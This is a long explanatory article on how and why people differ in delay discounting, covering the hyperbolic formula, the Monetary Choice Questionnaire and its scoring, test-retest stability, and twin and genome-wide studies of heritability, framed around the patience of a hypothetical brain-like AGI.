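# How and why people differ in delay discounting, and what this implies for the patience of a brain-like AGI

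## What is a discount rate, and how is it measured in a person?

Delay discounting means valuing a reward less because it comes later. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year, and many would even take $80 today over $100 next year. The more a person will give up to avoid waiting, the more steeply that person discounts. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) reports that other animals also discount delayed rewards, and that steep discounting in people is associated with lower savings, poorer health habits and several psychiatric disorders.

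Two fairly ordinary people, one somewhat patient and one somewhat impatient, can differ more than tenfold in how fast a delayed reward loses value for them, although their brains share the same basic design. Where do such differences come from, and do they mean that the patience of a brain-like AGI would vary widely with small differences in its parameters? A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do roughly any intellectual work that people do, that would learn from experience and pursue rewards using the same broad algorithms as the human brain, without copying any particular person's brain.

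### Two formulas for the value of a delayed reward

The standard formula in economics, and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards), multiplies a reward's value by the same number for every unit of delay:

V = A × γ^D

Here A is the amount, D the delay, V the value today, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per day, a reward loses 1% of its remaining value with each day of delay, so $100 is worth about $74 at a delay of thirty days and about $2.55 at a delay of a year. The agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that it takes into account, is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 days. This is called exponential discounting because value falls by the same proportion each day.

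Psychologists mostly use a hyperbolic formula that the psychologist J. E. Mazur published in 1987:

V = A/(1 + kD)

The number k is the discount rate, and a higher k means less patience. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k, because the bottom of the fraction then equals 2. The rates in the table below range from the lowest to the highest that the most common questionnaire can measure.

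| k (per day) | $100 in 30 days is worth | $100 in a year is worth | Delay that halves value (1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | about $99.50 | about $94.50 | 6,250 days (17 years) |
| 0.01 | about $77 | about $21.50 | 100 days |
| 0.25 | about $12 | about $1.10 | 4 days |

At thirty days, the hyperbola in the middle row gives nearly the same value as exponential discounting at γ = 0.99 ($77 against $74). At a year, the hyperbola leaves more than eight times as much value, because a hyperbolic discounter's daily rate of loss is k/(1 + kD), which starts at k and falls as the delay D grows. The γ that matches a given k therefore depends on the delay.

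A shrinking rate can cause preference reversal. Someone with k = 0.05 who can have $50 now or $100 in 30 days values the $100 at 100/2.5 = $40, so they take the $50. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the $50 is worth 50/4 = $12.50 and the $100 is worth 100/5.5, or about $18, so they plan to wait for the $100. Sixty days later, when the $50 is available immediately, they take it instead. An exponential discounter never reverses like this, because the extra 60 days multiply both values by the same γ^60, so the more valuable option stays more valuable.

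People's choices tend to follow the hyperbola more closely than the exponential curve. Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999), in *Discounting of delayed rewards in opioid-dependent outpatients*, fitted both curves to the same people's choices, and the hyperbola explained significantly more of the variation and left smaller errors. But that was one clinical group, and the wider evidence is more mixed. Economists often prefer a compromise, the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which discounts exponentially but also multiplies every delayed reward by a constant β below 1, a flat penalty for any delay. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, pooled 81 estimates of β from 62 papers and found an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards such as food or effort. Several earlier studies had found no such penalty for money when they controlled for factors such as the nuisance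 of collecting a later payment and doubts about whether the experimenter would pay. After correcting for selective reporting, Cheung and colleagues still found a penalty for money, though a smaller one (β = 0.87), and 36% of the individual estimates for money did not differ significantly from 1.

Discounting does seem to depart from an exponential, but for money the departure is modest on average and researchers dispute its exact shape. This matters less for ranking people than for translating a person's k into the γ of an artificial agent. The discussion of scoring below gives the reasons. A hyperbola might arise in the brain because several processes with different time scales add up to a hyperbola.

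### From choices to k

Researchers can't observe k directly, so they infer it from choices. The most widely used instrument is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ), which has 27 questions, each offering a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999) introduced this version in a study of 56 heroin users and 60 controls of similar age. The immediate sums ranged from $11 to $80, the delayed sums from $25 to $85, and the delays from a week to six months.

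Each question has its own tipping point, the k at which the two options are worth exactly the same. Setting the immediate amount A₁ equal to the discounted value of the later amount A₂ and solving for k gives

k = (A₂ − A₁)/(A₁ × D)

as CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, the manual page of a software kit for psychiatric assessment, derives it. Someone who takes the money now must have a k above the tipping point, and someone who waits must have a k below it.

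Two questions are enough to show how the net closes. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of endoscopy patients that used a nine-question version, work through this pair:

- "$54 today or $55 in 117 days" has its tipping point at 1/(54 × 117), or 0.00016. Even a small taste for having money now is enough to take the $54.
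- "$47 today or $50 in 160 days" has its tipping point at 3/(47 × 160), or 0.0004.

A person who takes the $54 but waits for the $50 has a k between 0.00016 and 0.0004. The scorer uses the geometric mean of these bounds (the square root of their product), which is 0.00025. This person is very patient, since at that rate money loses half its value only after 4,000 days, or about eleven years. The question at the other end of the questionnaire offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. Its tipping point is a k of 0.25, so only someone who discounts extremely steeply turns down the $85.

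The 27 questions form nine such rungs, each repeated with small, medium and large sums. If a person takes the immediate money on every rung up to some point and waits on every rung above it, the switch point determines k. Many people's answers are less consistent, so the scorer counts how many of them each candidate value of k predicts and keeps the best. Suppose that on one set of nine rungs a person takes the immediate money on the first, second and fourth and waits on the others. A switch after the second rung and a switch after the fourth each predict eight of the nine answers. When values of k tie like this, the scorer takes their geometric mean. The person's consistency score is the share of answers that the chosen k predicts.

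Yeh, Tegge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discounting of delayed rewards* that one completed questionnaire yields at least four estimates of a person's discount rate, one from all the questions and one from each of the three reward sizes. Researchers often add a fifth, the geometric mean of the three size-specific estimates. These estimates may differ, because discount rates often vary with the amount at stake, as Kaplan notes in the guide to his scoring software, *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*. So even within a single sitting, "a person's k" is an average over somewhat different values.

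Other tasks adjust each choice to the person's previous answers instead of using a fixed list. In an adjusting-amount task, the computer changes the immediate sum after every answer until the person is indifferent. Participants in *Decision Making and Impulsivity in Young Adult Cannabis Users* chose between $800 later and a varying sum now, making six choices at each of six delays. If each adjustment is half the size of the one before, six choices narrow the indifference point to a range of about $12. The researcher then fits the hyperbola to the six indifference points, one for each delay. A quicker variant fixes the amounts and adjusts the delay. In *Playing a video game is more than mere procrastination*, the first choice was between $50 now and $100 in three weeks. Taking the $50 shortened the next delay, and waiting lengthened it. After five answers, the task reaches the delay that halves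 the reward's value, which equals 1/k.

An area-under-the-curve score measures discounting without assuming that the curve follows a particular formula. The researcher plots the indifference points against delay, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath. Someone who values a reward at 60% of its full worth after six months and 40% after a year, the longest delay tested, scores 0.65. A person who did not discount at all would score 1. The score depends on which delays the researcher chose, and it cannot be used to predict the person's choices at delays outside that range.

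The simplest score is the share of questions on which a person chose to wait. Among the children in *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, that share correlated at −0.98 with the logarithm of k from the same answers. So on the MCQ, a score that doesn't assume a hyperbola ranks people in almost exactly the same order as one that does, which is why the dispute over the curve's shape does little harm to comparisons between people.

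### Why researchers compare ln k

Averaging raw values of k works poorly because k cannot fall below zero and its distribution has a long tail towards impatience. If nine people have k = 0.005 and one has k = 0.25, their mean is about 0.03, which is nearly six times the rate of the nine and far below the rate of the tenth. The mean of their logarithms corresponds to a k of about 0.007, which is much closer to the typical member of the group. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale also represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.0004 to 0.001 is the same size as the step from 0.1 to 0.25.

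On that scale people fall roughly into a bell curve, and *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* describes the distribution as usually nearly normal. The fit is imperfect even in a very large sample. In *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) analysed MCQ answers from 134,935 American customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, who were older and better educated than the general population. They report that taking logarithms brought k closer to a normal distribution but did not make it fully normal. They used base-10 logarithms, so a difference on their scale is multiplied by 2.303 to get a difference in ln k, the natural logarithm.

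Allen, Interian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity*, gave the MCQ to American undergraduates and report a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for −ln k in the 112 whose data they kept. This score is the natural logarithm of the delay, in days, that halves a reward's value, so higher scores mean more patience. The average student had a halving delay of about 110 days. A student one standard deviation more patient had a halving delay of about 446 days, roughly sixteen times the 27 days of a student one standard deviation more impatient than average.

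That figure comes from a small group of students, two thirds of them women, with an average age of 21, and adults in general may well vary more. But some of the spread is measurement noise, since in the studies Keidel and colleagues reviewed, the scores of people who took such tests twice correlated at only 0.5 to 0.8. A standard deviation of about 1.5 is a reasonable working value for ln k, with anything from 1 to 2 plausible for a particular sample.

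The standard deviation is needed to make sense of much of the research on discounting, because studies that compare groups usually report an effect size d, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. Multiplying d by the standard deviation of ln k gives back the difference in ln k, and raising e to that power turns the difference into a ratio:

ratio of discount rates = e^(d × SD of ln k)

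With d = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the ratio is e^0.75, or about 2.1. The typical member of the steeper group discounts about twice as fast, so a reward loses half its value for them in about half the time. The ratio depends a good deal on the standard deviation used.

| Effect size d | SD of ln k = 1.0 | SD of ln k = 1.5 | SD of ln k = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
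| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Allen and colleagues' own comparison makes a real case. Students who reported a past head injury averaged 4.2 on the patience score and those who reported none averaged 5.0. The gap of 0.8 is a ratio of e^0.8, or 2.2, and in terms of halving delays it is 67 days against 148. Divided by the standard deviation of 1.4, it is a d of nearly 0.6. (Whether the injuries had anything to do with it is another matter, since one yes-or-no question about the past cannot separate cause from circumstance.)

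A twofold difference in discount rate between the centres of two groups is smaller than the difference between people one standard deviation apart within either group, which is a factor of four or more. At d = 0.5, a person picked at random from the steeper group discounts more steeply than a person picked at random from the other group only about 64% of the time.

### Limits of the measure

Kirby and colleagues gave each participant a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen, but most studies since have used only hypothetical rewards. This seems to matter less than one would expect. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* cites earlier work in which people discounted real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates, and in Cheung and colleagues' meta-analysis, whether choices were real or hypothetical had no significant effect on β.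 Using money as the reward is a bigger concern, because people do not consume a payment the moment it arrives, and Madden and colleagues found that their patients discounted delayed heroin more steeply than delayed money. A person's k for money may therefore differ from their k for cigarettes.

The questionnaire is also coarse. Its nine rungs run from a k of 0.00016 to 0.25, each about 2.5 times the last, and a typical difference between two people spans only one or two of them. Repeating each rung at three reward sizes helps. When Yeh and colleagues deleted seven of the 27 answers at random from each of 512 complete questionnaires and filled the gaps mainly from the person's answers on the same rung, the resulting estimates still correlated at about 0.95 with the originals. But repetition doesn't help at the ends of the range. Someone who always takes the immediate money receives a k of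 0.25 whether the true figure is 0.3 or 3, so *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming* used a 36-question version with rungs up to a k of 4, at which a reward loses half its value in six hours. At the patient end, no delay in the MCQ is longer than about six months, so a halving time of seventeen years comes from extrapolating the formula.

Some people answer inconsistently because they are bored, confused or careless. Researchers usually drop the worst cases. Allen and colleagues excluded one student whose best-fitting k predicted fewer than 60% of the answers, and Thorpe and colleagues also removed erratic responders. Gelino, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Delay discounting data in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study* that the problem is worse with children, who give more atypical answers. Dropping erratic responders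 is sensible for estimating k, but it may also remove people whose erratic choices are part of what a study of impulsivity aims to measure.

A person's k can reflect more than impatience. The formula assumes that $100 is worth twice as much to a person as $50. If the second $50 matters less than the first, which is plausible for most people, then some who take $50 now look more impatient than they are. Cheung and colleagues describe how ignoring this biases estimates of discounting. The wording of the questions also matters. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) reviews experiments in which people discounted less when they saw a calendar date instead of a number of days. In another experiment it describes, people first named a price for a gadget due on a certain day. Those then asked how much cheaper it would have to be for them to accept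 a later delivery discounted much more steeply than those asked how much more they would pay to get it sooner.

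## How stable is a person's discount rate?

Discount rates can be stable in the sense that the most impatient people remain the most impatient from year to year, or in the sense that the group's average stays the same. Either can happen without the other. If everyone's k halved over a year, the order would stay the same and the two sets of ln k would correlate perfectly, although everyone had become twice as patient. If the values of k were shuffled at random among people, the average would stay the same, but the correlation would drop to about zero.

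### How well the order holds

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest estimate, pooling 262 measures of discounting from 39 samples in 30 publications. People's scores on two occasions correlated at 0.67 on average (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72). The group average barely changed, with a pooled d of 0.048 (interval −0.051 to 0.146), so the true change may well be zero. If d is in units of the standard deviation between people, and that standard deviation is 1.5 for ln k, then k shifted by about 7%.

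The pool also included probability discounting, which is the drop in a reward's value because it is uncertain. Scores were most reliable for delays, for money, in adults, and when the retest came within a month. An adult's k for money is therefore probably a little steadier than the pooled figure suggests.

Reliability estimates are similar whether the gap between tests is a few days or a year. In *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, people did the task in three sessions about four days apart, and the reliability of their log k was about 0.7 or higher. In *Delay discounting rates are temporally stable*, 53 staff and students at an Australian university bid in auctions to show what delayed sums were worth to them, and their rates correlated at 0.75 with their rates two weeks later. Kirby, who led the study that introduced the MCQ, found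 correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year.

The longest series comes from *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting* (2023), in which 680 people recruited online took the MCQ about every three months for two years. The correlation between any two rounds of testing was between 0.78 and 0.86, averaging 0.83, and the average change was only 0.04 standard deviations. These figures may slightly overstate the test's reliability, because people who answer the same 27 questions every few months may remember some of their answers, and crowdsourced participants who keep coming back for two years may be unusually careful. Still, correlations over a year or two are not much lower than correlations over a few weeks, which suggests that people's patience doesn't drift quickly.

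Adolescents' average discount rate can change while how they rank against one another stays fairly stable. *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015) tested 126 sixteen-year-olds and 111 eighteen-year-olds and retested them two years later. The correlation between the two tests was 0.67 in the younger group and 0.76 in the older one. The average discount rate fell modestly, as it tends to do at that age.

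Some studies find much lower correlations. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, area-under-the-curve scores from three sessions correlated at only 0.52 to 0.59, though the first and last sessions agreed at least as well as neighbouring ones. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 adults took the MCQ twice, about six months apart in 2020 and 2021, and their scores correlated at 0.51. But their scores on a short new discounting test, taken on the first occasion, correlated at 0.65 with their later MCQ scores. The earlier MCQ should have predicted the later one at least as well as the short test did, so a good part of the MCQ's low figure was probably due to noise or chance.

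### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves open

A correlation of 0.7 sounds high, and it is about as high as for many personality tests, but it leaves a lot of room for one person's k to move. If ln k has the same standard deviation (SD) on both occasions, the variance of the change is SD² + SD² − 2r × SD², and taking the square root gives

SD of change = SD × √(2(1 − r))

If ln k has an SD of 1.5 and a test-retest correlation of 0.7, the change in ln k between tests has an SD of 1.5 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 1.16, which is a factor of 3.2 in k. Roughly a third of people would therefore have a k more than about three times higher or lower on the second test, and half would shift by a factor of more than 2.2. Someone whose first test gave a k of 0.01 (a halving time of 100 days) could easily score 0.003 (about eleven months) or 0.03 (about one month) on the next.

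| Test-retest correlation r | SD of change in ln k | Half of people shift by a factor of more than | A third shift by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

(The table assumes an SD of 1.5 and a bell-shaped distribution of changes.)

Repeating a test before anyone's patience has had time to change can help show how much of this movement is noise. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) gave six short tests of patience to 181 users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone took all six tests twice in one sitting, without being warned about the repeat, and 93 of them took the tests again a month later. Correlations averaged 0.82 within the sitting (ranging from 0.72 to 0.91) and 0.79 over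 the month (0.72 to 0.82). Most of the inconsistency over a month was therefore already present within minutes, which suggests that it was noise. Memory probably raised the same-sitting correlations for some of the tests, in which case the true share of noise is even larger.

If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the observed correlation equals the test's reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's underlying rates. Dividing Kirby's one-year correlation of 0.71 by the reliability of 0.82 gives a correlation of 0.87 for the underlying rates. A one-SD change in a person's underlying k over a year would then be about twofold, compared with threefold for measured k, and noise would account for around 60% of the variance of the measured change. This split is rough because the 0.71 and 0.82 come from different tests. Using the two-year study's average correlation of 0.83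 instead of Kirby's figure would leave almost no real change.

Noise also inflates the measured spread between people. The SD of the persistent part of ln k is SD × √r, which is about 1.25 when SD = 1.5 and r = 0.7. On raw scores, a person one SD above the mean in impatience discounts about twenty times as fast as a person one SD below it. On the persistent part, the ratio is about twelve. So a single test overstates the differences, but fairly ordinary people can still differ tenfold or more once noise is removed.

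### Different rewards and different moments

If patience is a trait, someone who is impatient about money should also be impatient about other things. *Delay discounting of different outcomes* (Odum et al., 2020), a review, found clear evidence that people who discount money steeply also discount rewards such as food steeply. It found equally strong evidence that the rate depends on the reward. People discount food, drugs and sex more steeply than money.

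A fair comparison of discount rates across rewards needs amounts of equal value. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024), in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, describe an experiment that compared money with pizza and alcohol of the same dollar value. People discounted the pizza and the alcohol at similar rates, and both more steeply than the money. They also report strong reliability for a food version of the questionnaire across three sessions that were weeks apart. A person therefore seems to have several discount rates, one for each kind of reward. These rates differ, but someone who discounts one reward more steeply than other people do tends to discount the others more steeply too. Some of this correlation may come from how people take the test, because someone who hurries through the questions about money will probably also hurry through those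 about pizza.

Temporary influences can also shift the rate, but usually not by much. People discount less when they imagine future events in vivid detail, a technique called episodic future thinking. Rasmussen and colleagues cite a 2018 systematic review by Rung and Madden that covered this technique, mindfulness exercises and other manipulations. The effects were usually smaller than 0.2. If those are differences in SD units, an effect of 0.2 lowers k by about a quarter. That is small next to the twelvefold gap above, and it would be hard to see in one person's scores, because noise alone often changes k by a factor of two.

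Acute stress doesn't seem to change how people discount delayed money, although many psychologists had assumed that it makes people choose the immediate reward. A 2014 meta-analysis of 16 studies did find a moderate-to-large effect of stress, but Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, point out that only a minority of those studies had put people under stress and compared them with an unstressed group. Others had asked people how stressful their lives were, which may reflect long-standing hardship.

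Forbes and colleagues pooled eleven studies in which researchers induced stress and then gave participants a discounting task within two hours. For example, participants held a hand in near-freezing water, or gave a speech and did arithmetic in front of evaluators. The overall effect of stress on discounting was −0.18 SD, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20. The effect did not depend on whether the stressor was physical or social, whether participants were men or women, or whether the money was real.

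The meta-analysis undermines the claim that a large effect of stress is well established, but it doesn't show that stress has no effect. Its interval includes effects of more than half an SD, which would be a roughly twofold difference in k.

### Does k predict what people do?

A stable score is of limited interest unless it relates to behavior outside the test. Many studies report that steep discounters smoke more, save less and carry more debt, and the two-year MCQ study also found that smokers discounted more steeply. Arfer and Luhmann accept that these associations exist, but object that researchers have mostly fitted a model to a group of people and then judged it by how well it describes those same people, which overstates how well it would predict other people's behavior.

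They used cross-validation instead. They fitted the model to most of the sample, used it to predict outcomes for the people left out, and repeated this until everyone had been left out once. The outcomes for the 181 online workers included tobacco use, exercise, savings, flossing and late credit-card payments. For almost all of these outcomes, the patience scores did no better than a guess that ignored patience, and the one improvement, for hours of exercise, was tiny.

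That result might have come from something unusual about those particular outcomes, so Arfer and Luhmann tested a larger and more varied set, using national survey data on 7,127 Americans. Interviewers had asked these people, when they were between 41 and 50, how much extra money they would need to wait a month or a year for a $1,000 prize. Patience was significantly related to many of the 40 outcomes, including smoking, saving and seeing a dentist, but it was nearly useless for predicting what any one person did. Always guessing the more common answer to whether someone had a retirement account was right 52% of the time, and guessing from patience was right 57% of the time, which was one of the best results. For smoking, both methods were right about 73% of the time.

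Noise in the patience score cannot be the whole explanation. A test with a reliability of 0.7 should still show √0.7, or 84%, of the true correlation with an outcome. The two survey questions could be much less reliable than that, but a likelier reason is that smoking and having a retirement account depend on a person's parents, friends, employer and income as well as on patience. These results are compatible with real differences between groups, but they mean that k is a poor basis for judging an individual, and that a tenfold difference in k on a questionnaire need not produce nearly a tenfold difference in how far-sightedly two people live.

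### Could steady circumstances explain steady scores?

A person's score can stay steady because their circumstances do, even if they have no steady disposition. Someone who is short of money in both years has the same reason to take the cash today each time, and Rasmussen and colleagues note that choosing the smaller, sooner reward may be rational when resources are scarce. On this view, k partly measures people's finances. This can be tested, because people's discounting should then change when their circumstances do.

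Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, tested this at a centre in Boston that helps people on low and moderate incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten was paid according to one of their choices. The tax returns accurately recorded each person's income, unemployment, dependents and refund.

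Across the 1,446 sets of usable answers, the estimated monthly discount factor for the group as a whole was 0.954 in both years. Among the 203 people who gave usable answers both times, 73% of individual choices were the same a year later, and the correlation between choices in the two years was 0.46. Measures that combined several choices were no more stable. The point in each list where a person switched from the sooner sum to the later one had a year-to-year correlation of 0.43, and the monthly discount factors calculated from those points had a correlation of only 0.25.

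Among these 203 people, income rose by at least 30% for 54 and fell by at least 30% for 35, and 26 moved on or off unemployment benefits. Yet changes in income, employment, family size and refunds did not predict changes in patience. All the personal and financial variables together explained between 3% and 8% of the variation in how people's answers changed. The clearest pattern was that people who had been unemployed seemed, in some analyses, to have become more patient, which counts against the objection.

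Meier and Sprenger suspect that much of the remaining instability is just error. To check, they simulated people whose preferences never changed but who chose with some randomness. With about as much randomness as earlier experiments had found, the simulated choices correlated at 0.45 from one year to the next, almost exactly as the real ones did. This match is less convincing because the simulated correlation was only 0.09 when they used the amount of randomness estimated from their own data. Even in the simulation that matched the real correlation, more than 99% of the simulated people contradicted themselves somewhere in the lists, compared with 14% of the real ones.

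The study makes it unlikely that a change in income over a year has a large effect on discounting. It could have missed a moderate effect, because 203 people is a small sample and the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either one. The people who returned for the second measurement also earned more, and were more likely to have a degree, than those who did not.

The evidence on larger upheavals is mixed. Meier and Sprenger cite a 1970s study in which people's hypothetical discount rates rose as inflation climbed, which was sensible because later dollars were worth less. *The effects of COVID-19 on test-retest reliability in a behavioral measure* found generally significant correlations between scores from before, during and after the pandemic, though a significant correlation can still be low. An upheaval that affects everyone may change the average discount rate without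 much changing how people rank relative to one another.

None of this settles whether long-standing circumstances help set a person's discount rate in the first place. In the Boston data, people with higher incomes showed less extra preference for immediate money, though their monthly discount factors were no different. The comparison cannot show whether income shapes patience or patience shapes income. An adult's schooling, childhood poverty and genes hardly change from year to year, so any of them could keep a discount rate steady, and retesting the same adults cannot separate their effects.

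## How much of the difference between people is genetic?

Comparing twins can separate the effect of genes from that of upbringing, which retesting the same adults cannot do. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. So if identical twins resemble each other in patience more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

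### How twin studies arrive at a percentage

The basic method divides the variation between people into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part that goes with genes, which is the heritability. C is the part that goes with surroundings that twins share, such as their parents' income. E is everything else, including one twin's own experiences and plain measurement error. Identical twins share all of A and C, so the correlation between them is A + C. Fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so the correlation between them is A/2 + C. Subtracting the second correlation from the first and doubling the result gives

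A = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Suppose that ln k correlates at 0.50 between identical twins and at 0.30 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.40, shared surroundings account for 0.10, and the remaining 0.50 is E, which combines unshared surroundings and measurement error.

Anokhin, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *The genetics of impulsivity*, fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to data from 560 twins aged 16 and 18, including 134 identical and 142 fraternal pairs. The twins chose between a varying sum now and $100 after various delays. The heritability of k was 35% at 16 and 55% at 18, and that of the area-under-the-curve score was 46% and 62%.

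The same group had earlier given younger twins one real choice, between $7 now and $10 in a week. Heritability was 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14, and the same genes seemed to affect the choice at both ages. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* gives the same heritability figures. *Predictive Validity of Delay Discounting Behavior in Adolescence* (Isen, Sparks and Iacono, 2014) found that discounting was heritable in another 675 adolescent twins.

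Later papers quote different ranges for the heritability estimates for ages 16 and 18. Thorpe and colleagues give 35% to 62%, which covers both scores. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* gives 46% to 62%, which covers only the area score. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* gives 35% to 66%, although the highest figure in the original summary is 62%.

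The evidence that heritability rises through adolescence is weak. The four estimates for k do not rise steadily with age (30%, 51%, 35% and 55%), and they come from different tasks. The choice between $7 and $10 only shows whether a person's k is above or below 0.061. The samples are also small. With about 140 pairs of each kind, the formula above has a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points. The fitted models are probably more precise, but a constant heritability of about 45% would fit these results about as well as a rising one.

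Measurement error lowers all these figures, because it makes even identical twins differ. If a test's reliability is 0.7, a heritability of 35% to 55% in the scores means that genes account for 50% to about 80% of the persistent differences between people.

### What a heritability figure does not mean

A heritability of 50% means that half of the variation in impatience within one population, living in one set of conditions, is associated with genetic differences. The figure can change if the conditions change. It can't be used to divide one person's k of 0.01 into 0.005 from genes and 0.005 from upbringing.

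A highly heritable trait can be easy to change. If every pupil in a school took a course in planning ahead that halved their k, they would all become more patient, but the differences between them in ln k would stay the same, and so would heritability. If only a random half took the course, it would add a new source of differences between pupils, so heritability would fall, although nobody's genes had changed.

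A trait can have low heritability and still depend heavily on genes. Genes guide the growth of two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents. Similarly, twin studies detect only the genetic differences that make one person more patient than another, so they can't detect whatever genes give all human brains the capacity to weigh rewards against delays.

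### Searching the genome

To identify the genes involved, which twin studies don't do, researchers use a genome-wide association study. They measure millions of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the DNA where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each SNP, a person carries zero, one or two copies of the less common letter, and the researchers test whether people with more copies have a higher or lower ln k. They adjust for age, sex and ancestry. Without the adjustment for ancestry, a variant that is common in a group that discounts differently for cultural reasons would look like a cause.

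Testing so many variants at the usual 5% threshold would produce many false positives, so researchers require a P value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that passes the threshold marks a region of DNA, or locus, and the variant that affects the trait may be a different one in that region.

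*Genome-wide association study of delay discounting in 23,217 adult research participants* (2018) was the first large study of its kind. It found one locus, in the gene *GPM6B* (P = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸). It also estimated that all the measured variants together accounted for 12% of the variation in discounting (the SNP heritability).

Thorpe and colleagues repeated the analysis with almost six times as many people (134,935) and tested more than 14 million variants. They found 11 loci, but *GPM6B* was not among them (P = 0.053). If the effect had been real and as large as the first study suggested, its z-score (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) should have grown from about 5.6 to about 13. It fell to about 1.9, even though the new sample included people from the old one. Thorpe and colleagues conclude that the first result may have been a false positive, which is more likely because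 the variant is rare and lies on the X chromosome, and because the logarithm of k isn't perfectly normally distributed. They also mention that mice without the gene differ in behaviors related to impulsivity, but that doesn't show that this variant affects people.

The estimate of overall SNP heritability held up better. Thorpe and colleagues put it at 9.85%, with a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. Their method relies on the fact that when people inherit a variant along with many neighbours, its association with a trait also reflects the neighbours' effects. If very many variants affect a trait, these well-connected variants should show stronger associations than isolated ones, and we can estimate from the size of the difference how much all the variants contribute together. Hidden differences in ancestry would tend to raise the associations of all variants alike, but Thorpe and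 colleagues found almost no such general rise.

### How small the effects are

The strongest of the 11 associations is on chromosome 6, between the genes *MMS22L* and *POU3F2*, with a P value of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. This corresponds to a z-score of about 7.8. Squaring the z-score and dividing by the number of people gives the approximate share of the variation that goes with the variant:

7.76² / 134,935 ≈ 0.00045, or 0.045%

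The variant's effect on one person's k depends on how common the variant is. If half of the copies of that stretch of DNA in the population carry it, each copy of the variant shifts ln k by about 0.03 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that changes k by about 4.6%, enough to shorten a halving delay of 100 days to about 96. If only one copy in ten carries the variant, k changes by about 8%. Both changes are much smaller than the twofold shifts that measurement error often causes between two sittings of the same test.

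Since the other ten loci are weaker, all 11 together account for at most about 0.5% of the variation, or a twentieth of the SNP heritability. The rest of that heritability comes from variants too weak for even this study to identify. Even if every variant were as strong as the strongest, it would take about 220 of them to reach 9.85%, so the true number must be much larger. No known common variant controls patience on its own, which is the relevant point for a brain-like AGI.

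These figures also cast doubt on an older approach, in which researchers chose a few variants in advance, often in genes related to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. *Genetic basis of delay discounting in frequent gamblers* (Gray and MacKillop, 2014) followed up earlier findings of this kind in 175 weekly gamblers. Researchers would need about 17,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the strongest in Thorpe and colleagues' study, even at the 5% threshold. A sample of 175 can reliably detect only effects at least about a hundred times larger. Positive results from such small samples are therefore probably mostly due to chance, though a few rare variants could have large effects that genome-wide studies miss.

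Dopamine may still be involved. Thorpe and colleagues found that the same genetic variation in a region of chromosome 11 containing *DRD2*, the gene for one type of dopamine receptor, was associated with both steeper discounting and a higher risk of addiction. But when they linked their results to genes active in particular cell types, the genes were spread almost evenly across dopamine neurons, cortical neurons, neurons grown from stem cells, and astrocytes, which are support cells.

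Earlier studies had linked ten of the 11 loci to traits other than patience. Variants near the one on chromosome 6 are also associated with risk-taking, smoking, caffeine intake, bipolar disorder, years of education and body weight.

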